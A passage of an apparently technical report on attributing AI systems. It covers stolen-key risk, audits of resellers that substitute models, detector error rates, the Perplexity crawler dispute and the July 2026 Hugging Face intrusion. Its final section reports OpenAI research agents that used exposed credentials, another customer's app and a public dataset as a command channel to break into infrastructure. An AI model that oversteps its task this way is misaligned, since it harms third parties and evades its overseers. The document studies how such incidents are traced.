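Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two remedies and found both more robust against forgery than traditional rules. One keeps the likelihood ratio but changes how the verifier calculates it, to account for how secure each biometric is. According to Akhtar and colleagues, this method also uses sample quality and includes simulated forgeries in the training data.

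The same idea works for the ticket seller. Let s be the share of false claims that come from someone with a stolen attestation key. The attestation then passes for this share of false claims:

(1 − s) × 1% + s × 100%

If s is 5%, the result is 5.95%. The likelihood ratio of a valid attestation then falls from 80 to about 13 (80 / 5.95), while that of a failed attestation hardly changes.

| Identifier, fingerprint, attestation | Ratio without stolen keys | Ratio if s is 5% |
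|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, pass | 2,280 | 383 |
| fail, pass, pass | 51 | 8.6 |
| pass, fail, pass | 28 | 4.7 |
| pass, pass, fail | 5.8 | 6.1 |

With a threshold of 20, the seller now accepts only requests that pass all three checks (AND), rather than those that pass attestation and at least one other check. Under the old rule, it would accept 2.2% of false claims, compared with 0.18% under AND.

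Even a small chance of theft, s, can change the decision. A signed request with the right name but the wrong behaviour falls below the threshold once s exceeds about 0.4%, and a signed request with the right behaviour but the wrong name falls below it once s exceeds about 1.6%.

The difficulty is estimating s. Rodrigues and Govindaraju's follow-up paper, *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, notes that people had often judged a biometric's resistance to forgery subjectively, as low, medium or high. A seller has even less evidence, because nobody knows how many key thefts have gone unnoticed. The seller could calculate the decision for several plausible values of s and investigate any request whose decision changes.

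The calculation above assumes that a key thief is no better than other impostors at faking the name and behaviour. If every thief copies the name, the ratio for three passes is about 129 instead of 383, because a thief who passes the attestation check then also passes the name check.

A delay can also limit the damage from a stolen key. In the example by Ramil and colleagues, trades above $10,000 wait about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about four minutes to become final on the blockchain. An owner who notices the theft within the first nine minutes can therefore still stop the trade. A ticket seller could similarly hold large orders before issuing tickets, but this helps only if someone notices the theft and revokes the key in time.

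## Observation of deployed services and real incidents

Outside the laboratory, verifiers seldom learn whether they were right. In an audit of resold model access, almost half of the services tested seemed to run a different model from the one advertised, but estimating how many did requires error rates that nobody can measure on the services themselves. Detectors of AI-written text can make far more mistakes in use than on the texts used to set their thresholds. The best-documented incident, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, was solved by exact matches between two companies' records, not by behavioural fingerprints.

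### An audit of resold models

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their answers come from. The study found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

The researchers tested three of the services between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models, which gave 24 endpoints to check. They collected four signals for each endpoint:

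- **Fingerprint:** LLMmap, the method described earlier that compares answers to set questions with those of known models, either picks a different model or finds an unusually large distance from the claimed one.
- **Distribution:** Model Equality Testing (MET) finds that the reseller's answers and the official service's answers follow different distributions.
- **Performance:** The endpoint's accuracy on standard tests differs from the official service's.
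- **Metadata:** Response times vary more than twice as much as the official service's.

They combined the signals by counting each endpoint's flags. Three or four flags made an endpoint high risk, one or two made it medium, and none made it low. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) were high risk, nine were medium and four were low.

LLMmap also picked the wrong model for 11 endpoints, nine of which were in the high-risk group. The other two had only two flags each. Two endpoints that LLMmap matched to the advertised model were still high risk.

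The last two both claimed to run Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three resellers' versions of this model answered about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have saved money by serving the real model with less time to reason. If so, the claim about the model was true, but customers still didn't get what they paid for.

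The researchers call the four signals independent, but less reasoning could change the wording of the answers, their accuracy and their response times, producing three flags from one cause. If that cause is harmless or partly harmless, the three flags are much weaker evidence of a substituted model.

### How many of the models were fake?

Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of their methods on six endpoints they set up, three honest and three that secretly served another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. MET wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

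Fang and colleagues had found much higher error rates in the comparison described earlier. Under changed settings, their version of LLMmap rejected 63% of true claims and 77% of false ones.

The choice between these error rates changes the meaning of the audit. If a share s of endpoints serve the wrong model, then

share flagged = s × detection rate + (1 − s) × false alarm rate

LLMmap flagged 45.8% of the endpoints as serving the wrong model. If its detection rate is 95% and its false alarm rate is 3%, about 47% of the endpoints had substituted models. With Fang and colleagues' rates, LLMmap would be expected to flag 63% of endpoints even if every reseller were honest, so the audit result is also compatible with no substitution at all.

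Neither set of rates clearly applies to the resellers. Zhang and colleagues used only three honest endpoints and chose substitutes that resembled those they had already found in the audit. Fang and colleagues used an adapted LLMmap and deliberately changed the settings. A reseller might also change settings, but customers can't see whether it does.

In two of the 11 mismatches, LLMmap picked a larger model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). In two others, it picked Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reseller trying to save money has little reason to supply a larger model, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

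LLMmap matched "GPT-5" from two resellers most closely to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. MET also showed that the answers differed from the official service's on both benchmarks it used for GPT-5. Yet accuracy on competition mathematics fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, much less than expected from a switch to such a small model. The resellers may have used a model that wasn't on LLMmap's list, in which case GLM-4-9B was only the nearest candidate.

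Good performance doesn't prove that a model is genuine either. LLMmap matched the model one reseller offered as GPT-4o-mini to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. A customer who tested only science questions could easily miss this substitution.

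For future audits, Zhang and colleagues recommend avoiding an endpoint as soon as it fails any of four stages. This OR rule for raising an alarm means that a claim is accepted only if the endpoint passes all four stages. One stage checks whether the provider is a registered legal entity, which would rule out at least 15 of the 17 services whatever model they ran. That may be sensible for a customer who wants someone to hold responsible, but registration is weak evidence of which model answers the questions.

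### A cheaper test without field results

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for relays, which are services that pass requests on to models. The test asks a relay to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. For the four models with cost estimates, an audit of five such questions, asked 50 times each, costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

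For each question, the test compares the relay's answers with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted service and calculates a p-value. It then combines the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test:

T = average of tan(π × (½ − p))

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T) / π

A very small p-value produces a very large value of T, so one revealing question can determine the result. The table compares this with Fisher's method, described earlier.

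| Five p-values | Cauchy combination | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|
| One of 0.001 and four of 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| Five of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

The Cauchy method is better when one question reveals the substitution and the others don't. When all five give the same weak evidence, the combined result is no stronger than one alone. This loses evidence if the questions are independent, but it prevents an error they share from being counted five times. Under certain conditions, the method remains approximately valid for small p-values even when the tests are related.

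Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways one of 16 models could replace another. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over honest service and 15 possible substitutes.

They ran these tests on endpoints whose models they knew, not on commercial relays, so the method has no field results yet. Their experiments suggest that it may produce false alarms on relays. When they added instructions about the style or format of DeepSeek Flash's answers, the test rejected the genuine model in 99% to 100% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes. A rejection therefore shows that something about the service differs from the reference, but a customer needs other evidence to conclude that the model is different. A dishonest relay could also recognise the five questions and send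 only those to the genuine model.

### Error rates that change in use

False alarms are easier to measure for detectors of AI-written text because hardly anyone published AI-written web pages before 2022. If a detector flags a page from 2019, it is almost certainly wrong.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checked two detectors on over 5 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, the main detector, an open version of Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that contained English and another language.

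A newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, supports the view that these were false alarms. Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 of the old pages. The open version had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among those 1,593.

The false alarms were also concentrated on particular websites. The researchers think the open detector may have reacted to site templates, the standard text and layout that many pages share. If so, checking more pages from one site helps very little. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages, and five pages are checked from a human-written site. The detector would flag all five about twice in 10 million tries if its errors were independent, but 4.5% of the time if it flagged every page on 4.5% of such sites.

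### What drift does to a combined score

A verifier who uses the benchmark's error rates gives each flag too much weight. On a separate benchmark, the open detector caught 72% of AI-written English texts. At that detection rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 72 if the false alarm rate is 1%, 16 if it is 4.5%, and 2.5 if it is 28.5%. The product rule carries the overestimated ratio into the combined score, however accurate the other signals are.

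The next table shows how votes among three detectors change when the false alarm rate of one or all of them rises from 1% to 28.5%. It assumes the detectors are independent.

| Rule for flagging a text | All at 1% | One rises to 28.5% | All rise to 28.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| At least two agree | 0.03% | 0.6% | 20% |
| At least one flags it | 3% | 30% | 63% |

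Requiring detectors to agree lowers the false alarm rate, but the rate can still be many times higher than planned. In the web study, the second detector was Binoculars, which looks for text that is predictable to a language model. If each detector had wrongly flagged 1% of pages independently, both would have flagged 0.01% of pages. Instead, both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old English and bilingual pages, or 0.3%, which is 30 times as many.

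This increase came from wrong error rates for the individual detectors, not from errors they shared. If the detectors erred independently, the rates at which each flagged old pages would produce 5,422 joint flags, slightly more than the researchers found. The detectors were therefore independent on human-written text, as the product rule requires. Much of the theory recommends testing signals for correlation, but that wouldn't have revealed the wrong error rates.

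The detectors shared errors on AI-written text. On one benchmark, their misses had a correlation of 0.27, so both would miss about 13% of AI-written texts, compared with 7.6% if their misses were independent. Two "human" verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from independent detectors. Pangram 4's misses overlapped even more with those of the open version from the same developer, so Visokay and colleagues left it out of their combined model. That model estimates the detectors' error rates separately for different kinds of pages, then uses those estimates to correct the share of pages that appear AI-written.

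A threshold can work in use. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT's release. For the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. The researchers repeated their main analysis with Pangram and found similar results overall.

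The early result is more impressive because each applicant submitted five essays, and one flagged essay was enough to count the applicant. If errors were independent, a 1% false alarm rate per essay would wrongly flag about 5% of applicants, and a 4.5% rate would wrongly flag about 21%. The researchers also counted only essays that GPTZero labelled as AI-written with high confidence.

The essays were all in English and between 250 and 500 words long, so they varied much less than web pages. But the detectors differ too, since Pangram 4 also made very few false alarms on old web pages. A verifier therefore has to test each detector on the kind of text it will judge. Tests on old texts also can't show how often a detector misses AI writing, or whether it will wrongly flag people who have since begun to write more like chatbots.

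The ticket seller could similarly use logs from before the release of ChatGPT's agent to measure how often ordinary visitors match the agent's behavioural fingerprint, since none of those visits could have come from the agent. This wouldn't help the seller estimate how often impostors match it, because nobody was imitating the agent before its release.

### The dispute over Perplexity's crawler

Incidents provide a different kind of evidence because the parties sometimes compare records or answer an accusation. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of secretly visiting websites whose owners had told its bots to stay away. Cloudflare's staff had created new websites that search engines didn't list and instructed all bots not to visit them. When they asked Perplexity about these sites, its answers described their contents.

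Cloudflare also reported suspicious traffic on many other websites. After a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, visits arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from IP addresses that Perplexity didn't list as its own, and from networks that kept changing. Cloudflare used network signals and machine learning to build a fingerprint of this traffic, and attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to Perplexity.

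Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, the remote browsing platform, for Perplexity's. It said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It argued that opening a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web to collect data.

Like a planted canary, the test websites are strong evidence that Perplexity obtained the hidden content, but they are weaker evidence about who sent the other requests. If the fingerprint matches a browsing platform with many customers, it doesn't show which customer sent a request. If Perplexity's figures are right, at most 45,000 of the 3 million requests that Cloudflare counted (1.5%) were Perplexity's requests through Browserbase.

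Several signals could therefore be consistent with each other and still suggest the wrong company. A Chrome user-agent string, unlisted addresses and changing networks are all to be expected from a shared browsing platform, so they aren't three independent reasons to name Perplexity. Settling the question of volume would require comparing Cloudflare's logs with records of which customer sent each request.

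### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

The companies in the Hugging Face case compared their records. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had detected the attack earlier that week but didn't know whose agents were responsible.

The identifiers in its logs were misleading, and none of them named OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents logged in with Hugging Face users' credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. They ran some of the attack from another customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. They sent commands to the compromised machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face and stored files in an account at a company that the report calls "Organization 1".

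The agents' behaviour offered some clues. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They made every potentially destructive request to a cloud service using a setting that only simulates the result. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) adds that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. This suggested that the agents were trying to pass a test, but any organisation that used those tests could have been running the agents.

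A behavioural fingerprint probably wouldn't have helped outsiders much. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, so no one outside OpenAI could have had reference samples of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, ran without the public version's safeguards, so its behaviour might not have matched any samples outsiders had collected.

OpenAI had evidence too, but didn't connect it to Hugging Face. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its research network. On July 5 staff found that someone had taken over Artifactory, the server from which the agents downloaded software. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did so as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. (The timeline in Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental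 attack*, puts this contact on July 16.)

A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the account at Organization 1, where the agents had been storing files, including credentials for Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. The table shows what each company could contribute.

| Evidence | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
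|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Knew that an attacker had taken them | Found them among its agents' files |
| Account at Organization 1 | Had come across it in its investigation | Knew that its agents stored files there |
| Name of OpenAI's Artifactory server | Had come across it in its investigation | Knew that the server was its own |
| Agents' test runs | Could see only their effects | Could identify the test and the models |

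Each company needed the other's records to see why its own mattered. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server, but an outsider may not recognise an internal server's name. OpenAI had the credentials but didn't know that an attacker had used them against Hugging Face.

OpenAI writes that the two credentials raised the possibility that both companies were investigating the same incident, and that the server name and the shared account then strengthened the connection. The credentials alone weren't conclusive because a second attacker might have found them too. Such an attacker could also have got into the account, since its login details had been exposed on the internet before the attack. A verifier shouldn't multiply the evidence from the credentials and the account as if they were independent, because anyone who got into the account would also have found the credentials.

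The dates and OpenAI's records of its agents' actions were also important for attributing the July intrusion. In May, other OpenAI agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials and created a repository there, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the intrusion. Proof that OpenAI's agents had once used Hugging Face credentials would therefore not have shown that they carried out the July intrusion.

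The stolen credentials worked like random-string canaries, although nobody had planted them. Chocron and colleagues' protocol relies on an investigator asking vendors to search their logs, but in July 2026 nobody had asked OpenAI to do this. OpenAI made the connection only because it wanted Hugging Face to cancel some credentials.

One solved case can't show how often this kind of matching works. If OpenAI had deleted the files without contacting Hugging Face, the two investigations might have ended separately, and the intrusion would have remained an attack by an unknown agent. Nobody knows how many other incidents have ended that way, so an error rate can't be calculated.
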